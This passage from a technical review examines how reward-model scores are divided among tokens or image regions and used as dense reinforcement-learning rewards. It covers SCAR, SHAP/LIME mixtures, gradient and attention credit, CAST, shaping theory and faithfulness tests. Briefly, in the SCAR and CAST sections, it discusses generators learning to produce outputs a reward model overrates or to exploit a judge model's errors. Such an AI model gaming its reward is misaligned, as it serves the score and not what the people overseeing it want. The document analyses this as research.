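reward of token i = R_s + η × w_i × R_s, with w_i = |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|

where the sum runs over the tokens in the step and η is 0.5. They added these rewards to the usual outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which covers five benchmarks with images.

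| Model trained | Before training | Outcome reward only | With token rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0% | 47.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 54.9% | 57.5% |

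Token rewards improved results for every model on every benchmark. With token rewards, a smaller model also matched its best outcome-reward accuracy on one benchmark in a quarter to a third as many training steps.

These gains come from both adding the process reward model's step rewards and dividing them among tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the step rewards alone raised accuracy from 48.0 to 50.6 percent, so only the 3.2-point gain mentioned earlier comes from dividing them. The choice of process reward model mattered about as much, since the three that Wu and colleagues tried gave 53.8, 52.4 and 50.0 percent. In a separate comparison on mathematics and programming, their method averaged 40.7 percent, compared with 38.4 for SPRO, which derives token rewards from the generator's own probabilities, and 36.0 for PRIME, which trains a reward model alongside the generator.

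The formula uses the size of each influence but not its sign. Suppose a step with a reward of 1 has three tokens with influences of +0.6, −0.3 and +0.1. Their rewards are 1.30, 1.15 and 1.05, so the token that lowered the step's reward gets a larger reward than the one that raised it slightly. A version that kept the sign reached only 52.6 percent. The training results therefore suggest that the estimates find tokens that affect the reward model's score, but they are weaker evidence that the estimates identify which tokens raised it and which lowered it.

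There is also some doubt about which method produced the numbers. In the CVPR version, Wu and colleagues turn the influences into weights with a softmax, not with absolute values. They report 52.6 percent for the plain gradient and 53.8 percent for an integrated-gradient version whose formula they don't print. In the revised version, the same figures are for the signed and unsigned formulas, respectively. The main results list the same accuracy for each benchmark in both versions. Until someone reruns the comparison, it can't support the conclusion that integrated gradients beat the plain gradient, or that unsigned weights beat signed ones.

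Zhang and colleagues used a different test of whether the gradient's direction matters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, and compared g_i · e_i with two measures that use only the gradient's size. Another language model graded the answers on two medical and two academic test sets.

| Credit for each token | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
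| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-answer reward only | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Sum of absolute gradient values | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Length of the gradient vector | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

The first row comes from the paper's main results. Zhang and colleagues give different figures for that row in their comparison of gradient measures, and conclude that all the gradient measures beat the whole-answer reward. Those figures match the untrained model's scores. With the figures from the main results, the two size-only measures did worse than the whole-answer reward on two of the four test sets, while gradient times embedding beat it on all four. This is reasonable evidence that the product carries information that the gradient's size alone doesn't.

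### Attention weights as credit

An even cheaper method uses numbers that the reward model has already computed by the time it returns a score. In each layer, attention builds a new vector for each token from a weighted mix of vectors at other positions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Attention-Based Credit, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides the score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. If a_i is the weight on token i, its credit is

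credit_i = a_i × score

The credits add up to the score if the weights on the answer's tokens add up to 1, but the credits all have the same sign. Cao and colleagues criticize attention because it can't assign negative credit to text that spoils an answer. Suppose the weights in the guidebook answer are 0.5 for "not", 0.1 for "very" and 0.4 for "helpful". With a score of −0.4, the credits are −0.20, −0.04 and −0.16, so "helpful" gets a penalty. If a developer adds 4 to every score, which changes none of the predicted human choices, the credits become +1.80, +0.36 and +1.44, and "not" gets the largest bonus.

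Attention weights measure how much of each token's vector goes into the weighted sum, but not whether that vector raises or lowers the score. A token can have a large weight even if the output layer makes no use of its vector.

Cao and colleagues also object that the last layer misses much of the processing in earlier layers. By the last layer, the vector at "helpful" may already contain the information that "not" came before it. The network can then get the negation from that vector and put no weight on "not". In a model that processes text from left to right, information moves only forward, so this effect can shift credit only from earlier words to later ones. Credit could therefore collect toward the end of a text, including on words with little influence of their own. The size of this effect would have to be measured for each reward model.

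### Attribution to internal components

Many reward models have a linear output layer, so the score can be divided into positive and negative contributions without masking. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that uses this to divide the score among parts of the network. Each part processes the whole text, so its share does not show which words raised the score.

In the networks Nadaf studied, each of the 32 layers has an attention component and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running vector. At the last token, the final vector is the starting embedding plus the outputs of all 64 components, so multiplying by the output weights w splits the score:

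score = w · h_embed + Σ_components w · (component's output) + b

This leaves out a step that rescales the final vector before the output layer, which Nadaf treats as part of w.

Nadaf applied this method to two reward models with eight billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has a single output, while ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 has 19 outputs for different qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. For each model, he took about 695 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer from the benchmark RewardBench and attributed the difference in score between the two answers. For both models, the MLP in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors to this difference in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three main categories.

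Nadaf used activation patching to test whether large contributors were also causally important. He ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced one component's output with that component's output for the rejected answer, and measured how much the score changed. He repeated this for all 64 components and compared their ranking by score change with their ranking by attribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

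| Category | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |

The averages are −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLPs had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points. Nadaf concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but cannot replace patching to support causal claims.

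The evidence is much weaker than 695 pairs would suggest. Each correlation in the table comes from one pair of answers, because patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair. Attribution took about 10 seconds. The result also depends on the type of correlation used. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 and statistically significant, which Nadaf attributes to a few extreme components.

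The two methods were also unlikely to agree, because they measure different things. Attribution counts only what a component adds directly at the last token. Patching changes the component's output throughout the text, so every later layer uses the altered values. If the first MLP's output helps the tenth layer produce something that raises the score, attribution counts the effect under the tenth layer only, while patching also counts it under the first MLP.

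Some of the patching effects may be artifacts. The drop of 30.31 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected answers in that category. Making the preferred answer look like the rejected one should lower the score by about that gap. A much larger drop suggests that the patch put the network into a state it never reaches on real text. This could easily happen because patching pairs the two answers position by position, even though their words don't line up. In addition, the attribution for ArmoRM uses the plain average of the 19 output directions instead of the prompt-dependent combination that produces the actual score.

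In another experiment, the linear view predicted the effects of interventions well. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, from Skywork's internal vectors and added different amounts of each to the running vector. The more closely a direction aligned with w, the more the score rose. Agreement had the closest alignment, a cosine of 0.340, and raised the score by about 1.0 point per unit added. Hedging had the weakest, 0.245, and raised it by about 0.7. This relationship would be least surprising if the directions were added near the output, where few layers remain to transform them.

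## Token attributions used as training rewards

A reward model scores a text only when it is complete, but reinforcement learning has to adjust the probability of every token in it. The simplest rule scales each token's adjustment by the total reward that follows it. If the only reward is the final score, this total is the same for every token in the answer. When an answer scores well, a correct instruction and a pointless aside therefore both become more likely. Training distinguishes useful text from pointless asides only over many answers, because the asides also appear in low-scoring ones.

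Cao et al. and Koo et al. both train with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. A common PPO setting reduces credit by 5 percent for every token between a choice and a reward. Until the critic makes useful predictions, a reward that arrives 50 tokens later counts for 8 percent of its value, and one that arrives 100 tokens later counts for 0.6 percent. Dense rewards shorten this distance by giving part of the score right after the words that contributed to it.

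### SCAR

SCAR pays each unit's Shapley share at the unit's last token. A mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score arrives this way:

reward at token t = penalty_t + α × (share of the unit that ends at t) + (1 − α) × (full score, if t is the last token)

The penalty is the usual one for drifting from the original generator. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training on a single final score, while α = 1 replaces that score completely with the shares. Cao and colleagues use α = 1.0 for summaries and 0.8 for their other two tasks.

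The shares in the guidebook answer are −1.30, −0.10 and +1.00, with the empty-input score set to 0 as in SCAR's definition. The table leaves out the penalty and uses α = 0.8.

| Word | Reward, final score only | Reward, SCAR | Total from this word on, final score only | Total from this word on, SCAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | 0 | −1.04 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| very | 0 | −0.08 | −0.40 | +0.64 |
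| helpful | −0.40 | +0.72 | −0.40 | +0.72 |

A single final score penalizes "not", "very" and "helpful" equally. SCAR applies the penalty for "not" before "very" and "helpful", so it no longer counts against those two words.

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 small continued the opening words of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive reviews. In the second, Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts, and the summaries were scored by a reward model that had correctly predicted 74 percent of human choices. In the third, the seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA answered requests from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons. The baselines were the final score alone, the same score divided evenly over all tokens, and attention credit. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one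 of SCAR's developers, gives the average test scores for all four methods and their spread over five training runs.

| Task | Final score only | Even spread | Attention credit | SCAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Requests | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

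SCAR had the highest average on every task. Its lead over attention credit on film reviews is smaller than the spread across the attention runs, but its lead on summaries is large and clear.

These scores come from the same models that supplied the training rewards, so Cao and colleagues also had language models judge about 1,000 outputs on each of the last two tasks. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the win rates to expect if the reward models' score leads predicted preference well.

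| Comparison | Lead in average score | Win rate implied by the lead | Judge's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, SCAR against final score only | 2.75 | 94% | 61.2% |
| Summaries, SCAR against attention credit | 1.50 | 82% | 60.3% |
| Requests, SCAR against final score only | 0.38 | 59% | 56.3% |
| Requests, SCAR against attention credit | 0.72 | 67% | 54.9% |

The implied rates are somewhat too high because they treat every pair of outputs as having the average lead, but that probably doesn't explain the drop from 94 to 61 percent. More likely, the generator learned to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but the judge doesn't value. A signal that trains the generator more effectively to raise the score also trains it more effectively to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

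Cao and colleagues also plotted the reward for film reviews against the generator's distance from its starting point. SCAR reached higher rewards than ordinary training at the same distance. They take this as a sign that the gains are genuine, but the reward in that plot is again the classifier's own output.

Computing the shares is slow. On one A100 GPU, 1,000 training steps on summaries took 48 hours with tokens as units and 7 hours with phrases. The rewards were similar, although each version was run only once. Per hour of computation, SCAR with single tokens did worse than attention credit, while SCAR with phrases did better than all the baselines.

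### Softmax weights and a search for the best mixture

Koo and colleagues divide the score among the tokens in proportion to positive softmax weights, which they compute from SHAP or LIME values. They then mix the result with the ordinary final reward:

reward at token t = w₁ × (softmax weight of t) × score + w₂ × (score, if t is the last token)

where w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Further terms can add weights from LIME or from attention.

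The softmax removes negative credit. Suppose an answer scores 1.0 and consists of a correct instruction, a neutral remark and an insult.

| Sentence | Share of the score | Softmax weight | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | +2.0 | 0.84 | +0.84 |
| Neutral remark | 0.0 | 0.11 | +0.11 |
| Insult | −1.0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |

The insult lowered the score by a point, yet it earns a bonus of 0.04. PPO compares rewards with the critic's predictions, so the insult can still become less likely if the critic predicted more than that. But the gap between the instruction and the insult shrinks from 3 points to 0.8. When the whole answer scores below zero, as in the guidebook answer, the order reverses, and words that raised the score earn less than words that lowered it.

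The softmax can also even out the differences between tokens in long answers. Two tokens with shares of +0.1 and −0.1 get softmax weights that differ by only 22 percent. If most shares in a 200-token answer are that small, the softmax spreads the score almost evenly, and the attribution has little influence on training unless a few tokens have very large shares.

To choose the mixing weights, Koo and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, a search method for settings that are slow to test. It works as follows:

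1. Pick a set of mixing weights and train the generator with them on 80 samples.
2. Measure the average score on held-out prompts.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score for weights not yet tried, with a margin of uncertainty.
4. Use the model to pick the most promising weights for the next trial, and continue training from the best generator so far.

The search runs for 25 trials, and the first five use weights spread over the possible range. A full training run then uses the best weights. In the runs without a search, Koo and colleagues gave the token rewards a weight of 0.8.

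They trained an OpenLLaMA model on HH-RLHF and a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback, another dataset of compared answers. To calculate the win rates, GPT-4 Turbo compared each generator's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length. GPT-4 Turbo also rated answers out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversations.

| Reward for training | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate | MT-Bench |
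| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting point) | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.20 |
| Final score only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% | 7.28 |
| SHAP, searched | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% | 7.37 |
| LIME, searched | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% | 7.59 |
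| SHAP and attention, searched | 6.47 | 56.9% | 4.48 | 51.1% | 7.71 |
| LIME and attention, searched | 6.30 | 54.1% | 4.45 | 55.0% | 7.03 |
| SHAP and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |
| All three, searched | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% | 7.38 |

SHAP without the search had mixed results. On HH-RLHF, its reward score was slightly below that of ordinary training and well below that of attention credit, but its win rate was higher than both. On UltraFeedback the pattern reversed, with a higher score but the lowest win rate of the methods without a search. It also had the best MT-Bench result in the table. Koo and colleagues argue from the HH-RLHF results that token rewards protect against overfitting to the reward model, but SHAP's win rate on UltraFeedback is evidence against this.

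The searched mixture of SHAP and LIME did best overall. Adding attention to it made every result worse, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials were probably too few to tune that many weights. The searched methods may also have gained from the extra training during the trials and from repeatedly keeping the best generator. No baseline applied the same procedure to the final score alone, so the results can't rule this out. The table has no margins of error. Koo and colleagues report a margin of 4 percentage points for a subset of the HH-RLHF comparisons, so many of the gaps between win rates could be noise.

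### Whether the best generator stays the same

Extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer robot that earns a bonus each time it touches the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Both research teams use a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell to argue that their token rewards avoid this problem.

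The theorem concerns potential-based shaping. A potential Φ attaches a number to each state, and for a language model the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. A move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, equal to 1 for text. As *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) summarizes the theorem, this form is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee that the best behavior stays the same. The reason is that the value of each possible next action changes by −Φ(s), as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. That amount depends on the text so far but not on the next token, so the ranking of next tokens stays the same at every point in the text.

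The proof for SCAR is meant to find such a potential but never gives one. Instead, it shows that the shares of each finished text add up to its score, so every text earns the same total reward as before. This proves that the same generator still has the highest expected total reward. It doesn't prove that PPO moves toward that generator, because PPO adjusts a token's probability using only later rewards. Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless when they are already fixed, but in SCAR the Shapley share of an early sentence depends on the sentences that follow it.

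Suppose a prompt asks how to clean a toaster, and the answer begins "Unplug it first." That sentence alone scores 0.4, and an empty input scores 0. The generator can continue with "Then brush between the wires", which is dangerous advice without the first sentence, or with "Then wipe the outside."

| Second sentence | Its score alone | Score of both sentences | Share of the first sentence | Share of the second sentence |
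| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brush between the wires | −0.4 | 2.0 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| Wipe the outside | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

The complete answer is better with brushing. But PPO gives the first sentence's share of the reward before the generator chooses the second sentence. The reward that remains at that choice is 0.6 for brushing and 1.1 for wiping, so PPO favors wiping. With α = 0.8 the values are 0.88 and 1.20, and PPO still favors wiping. It favors brushing only if α is below about 0.44.

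*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method with a similar failure. The method turns any reward into a potential that also depends on actions. The first action stays optimal, but later actions can be wrong.

The proof by Koo and colleagues defines the potential as the running total of the attributions up to the current token. But the attributions are computed from the finished text, so two answers with the same opening can have different potentials at the same point in that opening. The potential is therefore not a function of the state, although the theorem requires it to be.

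The potential also doesn't disappear at the end of the text. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that in tasks that end, shaping can leave an extra term in the total reward. In Koo and colleagues' proof, that term is roughly a multiple of the score, so the total becomes (1 + w) times the score, where w is the weight on the attributions. The same texts rank highest, but the penalty for drifting from the original generator is smaller relative to the score, so a different generator becomes optimal.

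The reward that Koo and colleagues actually use avoids this scaling. The softmax weights and the mixing weights each add up to 1, so each text receives its original score, provided that none of the softmax weight goes to the prompt's tokens. As with SCAR, each text keeps its total reward, but individual choices within the text lack the protection that potential-based shaping would give.

The change in score as the text grows does meet the condition. In the toaster example, the second sentence would earn 1.6 for brushing and 1.2 for wiping, which ranks them correctly. The units are added only in reading order, so each reward depends only on what the generator has written so far, but the reward model has to score unfinished texts. Zhang criticizes earlier dense rewards for this reason and presents SCAR as the solution, although SCAR needs scores for texts with gaps in them.

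Another suitable potential is the average score over many possible endings for the text so far. Each token's reward is then its advantage, meaning how much the expected score rises or falls when the generator chooses that token. Pan, Mordig and Schölkopf adapt a method for estimating advantages to pairwise preferences in *Estimating Effects of Tokens in Preference Learning* and apply it to HH-RLHF. This approach needs no masking, but it measures a different quantity from a Shapley share.

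Developers could also keep SCAR and reduce α to 0 during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that shrinks shaping rewards in this way, so that the original reward alone determines the final result.

### What better training shows about the attributions

A generator can improve when trained on attributions even if they don't identify the words that matter. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the even spread contains no information about which words matter, yet it raised the film review score by 0.87 points, more than a third of SCAR's gain of 2.41. Part of SCAR's advantage on that task may therefore come from giving rewards earlier, regardless of which words receive them. The even spread raised the score by only 0.08 points on summaries and lowered it by 0.76 on requests.

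SCAR's lead over the even spread is better evidence about the attributions than its lead over ordinary training. SCAR beat the even spread by 1.54 points on film reviews, 2.67 on summaries and 1.14 on requests, so the shares very probably carried some useful information. But they could be useful without being accurate. In Cao and colleagues' example film review, "moving" gets 4.0 points out of 10 and "powerful" gets 2.2. Training would probably go much the same way if the two numbers were swapped, because both would still encourage praise. Wu and colleagues' gradient estimates also improved training with their signs removed.

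Koo and colleagues didn't test spreading the reward evenly across tokens, which matters because the softmax may make their token rewards nearly even. They report that token rewards greatly reduced the critic's prediction errors. An even spread might do the same, since the reward left to predict would shrink steadily through the text.

The two studies also report conflicting results for one baseline, attention credit. Both trained a seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on HH-RLHF with the same reward model, but attention credit scored 0.30 points higher than ordinary training in Koo and colleagues' experiments and 0.34 points lower in Cao and colleagues'. Differences in the starting model or training details can evidently change results by about as much as SCAR's 0.38-point lead over ordinary training on the same dataset.

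No independent team seems to have published a replication of either study. Later papers mostly extend the idea. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies Shapley values to rewards for several candidates in one response, and *SAVOIR* (2026) uses them to divide credit among a speaker's utterances in a conversation. Compared with a baseline in which a language model assigns the credit, *SAVOIR*'s full method improved how well speakers achieved their goals by 7.5 percent. A version that kept the Shapley formula but used the conversation's final outcome as v(S) gained 4.2 percent. If v(S) is that same number for every nonempty set of utterances, symmetry gives each utterance an equal share, and the 4.2 percent gain would come from spreading credit evenly rather than from finding the important utterances.

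The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) suggests using SCAR as a gold standard for judging methods that need less compute. That seems premature, because SCAR's shares depend on the masking rule and the partition tree, and higher rewards after training don't show that those choices were right. A more direct control would be to train with the same shares shuffled among the words. If that worked equally well, the attribution would have contributed nothing.

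### CAST: separate scores for parts of an image

The closest work on images includes a control of this kind, but it doesn't divide a reward model's score. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, score each requirement of a prompt separately and then locate it in the picture. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the requirements include the number of bicycles, their color and their position. The method has four steps:

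1. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answers a question about each requirement, and the probability it gives to the correct answer is the requirement's score.
2. The same model processes the picture with the prompt as its fixed response. The attention from the words for each requirement to the picture gives a map, scaled to an average of 1.
3. For each requirement, the method compares 16 pictures made from the same prompt. A picture's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
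4. The method multiplies each map by its advantage and adds up the results. The sum determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each patch of the picture.

Suppose a picture has the right number of bicycles but the wrong number of cows, so the bicycle advantage is +1 and the cow advantage is −1. The bicycle map is 3 on the bicycle patches and 0.5 on the cow patches, and the cow map is 0.5 on the bicycle patches and 3 on the cow patches. Multiplying each map by its advantage and adding the results gives the bicycle patches 3 − 0.5 = +2.5 and the cow patches 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. If the two advantages were instead averaged into a single reward, it would be 0, and the picture would contribute nothing to training.

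Yu and Lu chose separate scores partly because they think PickScore's scores vary too little to train the best current generators. On 307,772 pictures from four generators, the standard deviation was less than 5 percent of the average. This is weak evidence, because a preference score's zero point is arbitrary and the training method divides by the spread within each group. Stronger evidence is that PickScore agreed with GenEval 2, a benchmark that checks the prompt's requirements in detail, on only 52.5 to 56.7 percent of picture pairs.

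The experiments used two generators, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, to compare CAST with Flow-GRPO, a standard method that used the average of the same requirement scores as a single reward. Each method had 2,048 pictures for training. On GenEval 2, FLUX.2-dev rose from 83.2 to 84.5 with Flow-GRPO and to 86.0 with CAST. Qwen-Image-2512 rose from 78.0 to 79.6 with Flow-GRPO and to 80.8 with CAST. On 50 hard prompts, CAST's gain was 1.93 times as large as Flow-GRPO's for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times as large for Qwen-Image-2512. The maps added little computation. For FLUX.2-dev, CAST took 32.9 GPU hours, compared with 32.4 for Flow-GRPO.

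The next table separates the effects of scoring by requirement and weighting by region.

| Training signal for FLUX.2-dev | GenEval 2 |
| --- | --- |
| One reward, no map | 84.54 ± 0.11 |
| Separate rewards, no maps | 85.12 ± 0.14 |
| One reward, one combined map | 84.91 ± 0.16 |
| Separate rewards, shuffled maps | 85.00 ± 0.15 |
| Separate rewards, matching maps (CAST) | 85.95 ± 0.10 |

Giving each requirement the wrong map was no better than using no maps, while the matching maps added almost a full point. This is good evidence that the maps contain information about where each requirement appears in the picture. However, the error margins are based on four rounds of image generation from each trained model, not four training runs.

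Qwen3-VL-8B supplied both the training rewards and the GenEval 2 scores, so part of the gain on GenEval 2 could come from images that exploit its errors. CAST also raised scores on a separate benchmark of overall image quality, from 52.8 to 53.4 for FLUX.2-dev and from 50.7 to 51.3 for Qwen-Image-2512. These gains are smaller, but they make it less likely that the generators only learned to exploit Qwen3-VL-8B's errors.

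## Tests of whether an attribution is right

Better training results are only indirect evidence that an attribution is correct. More direct tests change the input and compare the resulting change in the reward model's score with the change the attribution predicts. An attribution is *faithful* to the degree that the two match.

Nguyen points out that a test should change only the units that could receive a share and should measure the same quantity that the attribution divided. In experiments with a language model, attributing a token's log probability instead of its raw output value changed how the prompt's words ranked by share, and the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.57. A test that measures one of these quantities could therefore reject a correct attribution of the other.

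### Deletion and insertion curves

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT with deletion and insertion curves. The deletion test removes units from the full input, and the insertion test adds them to an empty one. Both start with the unit that was attributed the largest share of the score, and each curve plots how the score changes. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

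In the guidebook answer, deleting "helpful" lowers the score from −0.4 to −1.2, then deleting "very" leaves it at −1.2, and then deleting "not" raises it to −1.0. The curve formed by these scores depends only on the order of the words' shares, not their sizes. Attributions computed with deletion, mask tokens and sampled words all put the words in this order, so their curves are identical, although they give "not" shares of −0.97, −0.17 and −1.40.

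The result also depends on how the test removes the units. Suppose blurring a strip of bricks lowers a picture's score by 0.8 and blurring the bicycle's bell lowers it by 0.3, while inpainting them lowers it by 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. A leave-one-out map made with blur ranks the bricks first, and one made with inpainting ranks the bell first. In a deletion test, the blur map causes the larger first drop if the test uses blur (0.8 against 0.3), and the inpainting map does if it uses inpainting (0.3 against 0.1). Neither test shows which map is better, because each repeats the measurements used to make one of the maps.

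Tests that use the sizes of the shares have the same bias. There are seven ways to remove one or more words from the guidebook answer. For each, the predicted drop in the score is the sum of the removed words' shares. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual drops.

| Attribution computed with | Tested with deletion | Tested with mask tokens | Tested with sampled words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
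| Deletion | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.11 |
| Mask tokens | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.57 |
| Sampled words | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.09 |

All three attributions are exact Shapley values, and each does best when the test uses its own masking rule. The KernelSHAP formula explains this, since Shapley values are the shares that best fit the scores of inputs masked in one particular way. A fairer test uses a masking rule that none of the compared attributions used. For example, the last column is a fair comparison of deletion and mask tokens, but not of either with sampled words.

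The bias is probably strongest when a method searches directly for regions that do well under masking. Gu and colleagues sample sets of regions, keep the sets with the highest masked outputs, sample more sets like them, and evaluate the result with insertion and deletion curves. In one example, where a vision-language model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a picture, the search raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.772 to 0.889. The method clearly finds a few regions that preserve the answer under this masking, but it optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

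At a minimum, an attribution's curve should be better than the curves for random orders. In Nguyen's experiments, integrated gradients beat random orders for 91 percent of the tokens under deletion and 78 percent under insertion. These results were only weakly related to how closely the shares added up to the correct total, so the ranking needs to be tested even when the total is correct.

### Models with a planted rule

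A researcher who knows exactly how a model computes its output also knows the correct attribution. A network trained on artificial pictures with a known labeling rule may get the labels right in some other way, so knowing the rule isn't enough. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100 percent accuracy by using the objects at the edge of each picture and ignoring those in the center, although the rule included both.

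They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. The main network has 17 layers and counts the pixels of each color in pictures of colored patches on a uniform dark background. Pixels of a given color raise the output for that color and pixels of rival colors lower it, so the correct map includes both positive and negative values. To pass, a method must score at least 0.5 on a measure that penalizes both highlighting irrelevant pixels and missing relevant ones.

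Integrated gradients and occlusion passed only when the replacement pixels had exactly the background color, an RGB value of (20, 20, 20). Integrated gradients failed with black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same. LIME passed with regions from Segment Anything but failed with regions from an older segmentation algorithm. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. If a developer used the attributions as training rewards, this error would cause training to penalize parts that had raised the score.

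Zhang and colleagues also used hand-set networks to evaluate three removal tests. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colors and another in which any unfamiliar color sends random signals into the counting layers. They ranked the attribution methods by how well each matched the correct map, then by each removal test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the test ranked the methods correctly.

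| Test | Network that ignores unfamiliar colors | Network that reacts to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the second network, the insertion test's ranking had almost no relation to the correct one. Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the change in output follows the summed shares of the removed pixels, did best with both networks. A reward model that treats blur as a defect is more like the second network, so insertion and deletion curves are somewhat suspect for such a model. But all the networks in these experiments were simple image models, and none was a transformer, the type of network most reward models use.

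A developer can also add a known rule to a real reward model's scoring code, such as a bonus of 1 point whenever the word "regards" remains in the answer. By linearity, the exact Shapley value of "regards" must then rise by 1, and the other words' values must stay the same. If the bonus requires both "kind" and "regards", each of those two values must rise by 0.5. This test catches software errors, such as token positions that are off by one, and shows how much the values are distorted when only a few masked versions are scored. It can't detect a bad masking rule, because the bonus depends only on which words remain, not on how the others are masked.

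### Repetition, retraining and random weights

Repeating an estimate with new random sets measures only its sampling error. Changing the masking rule is a harder test. In the guidebook answer, the share given to "not" stays negative when the rule changes, but its size changes. Agreement between rules can still mislead if they share a fault, as when deletion and blank spaces both leave an ungrammatical sentence.

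If retraining a reward model changes its attributions, the old and new attributions may both be right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. For example, long answers tend to be detailed, so one reward model might rely mostly on length and another, trained separately, mostly on detail, and both could predict human choices equally well. A faithful ranking puts length first for the first model and detail first for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to put one feature ahead of the other, so no ranking meets all three requirements.

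Another check, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Adebayo and others, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the attribution. If the map hardly changes, it must come mostly from features of the picture, such as edges, rather than from what the network learned. Passing this check is weak evidence that a Shapley attribution is right, because Shapley values are calculated from the network's scores and will change with them even if the masking rule is poor. For PickScore, comparing the map with one from the original CLIP might be more informative. If the two maps are the same, PickScore's map shows nothing specific to training on human preferences.

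### Inputs the model never saw

The most general objection to removal-based attributions is that most partly masked inputs are off-distribution. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values offer no good way to avoid this problem.

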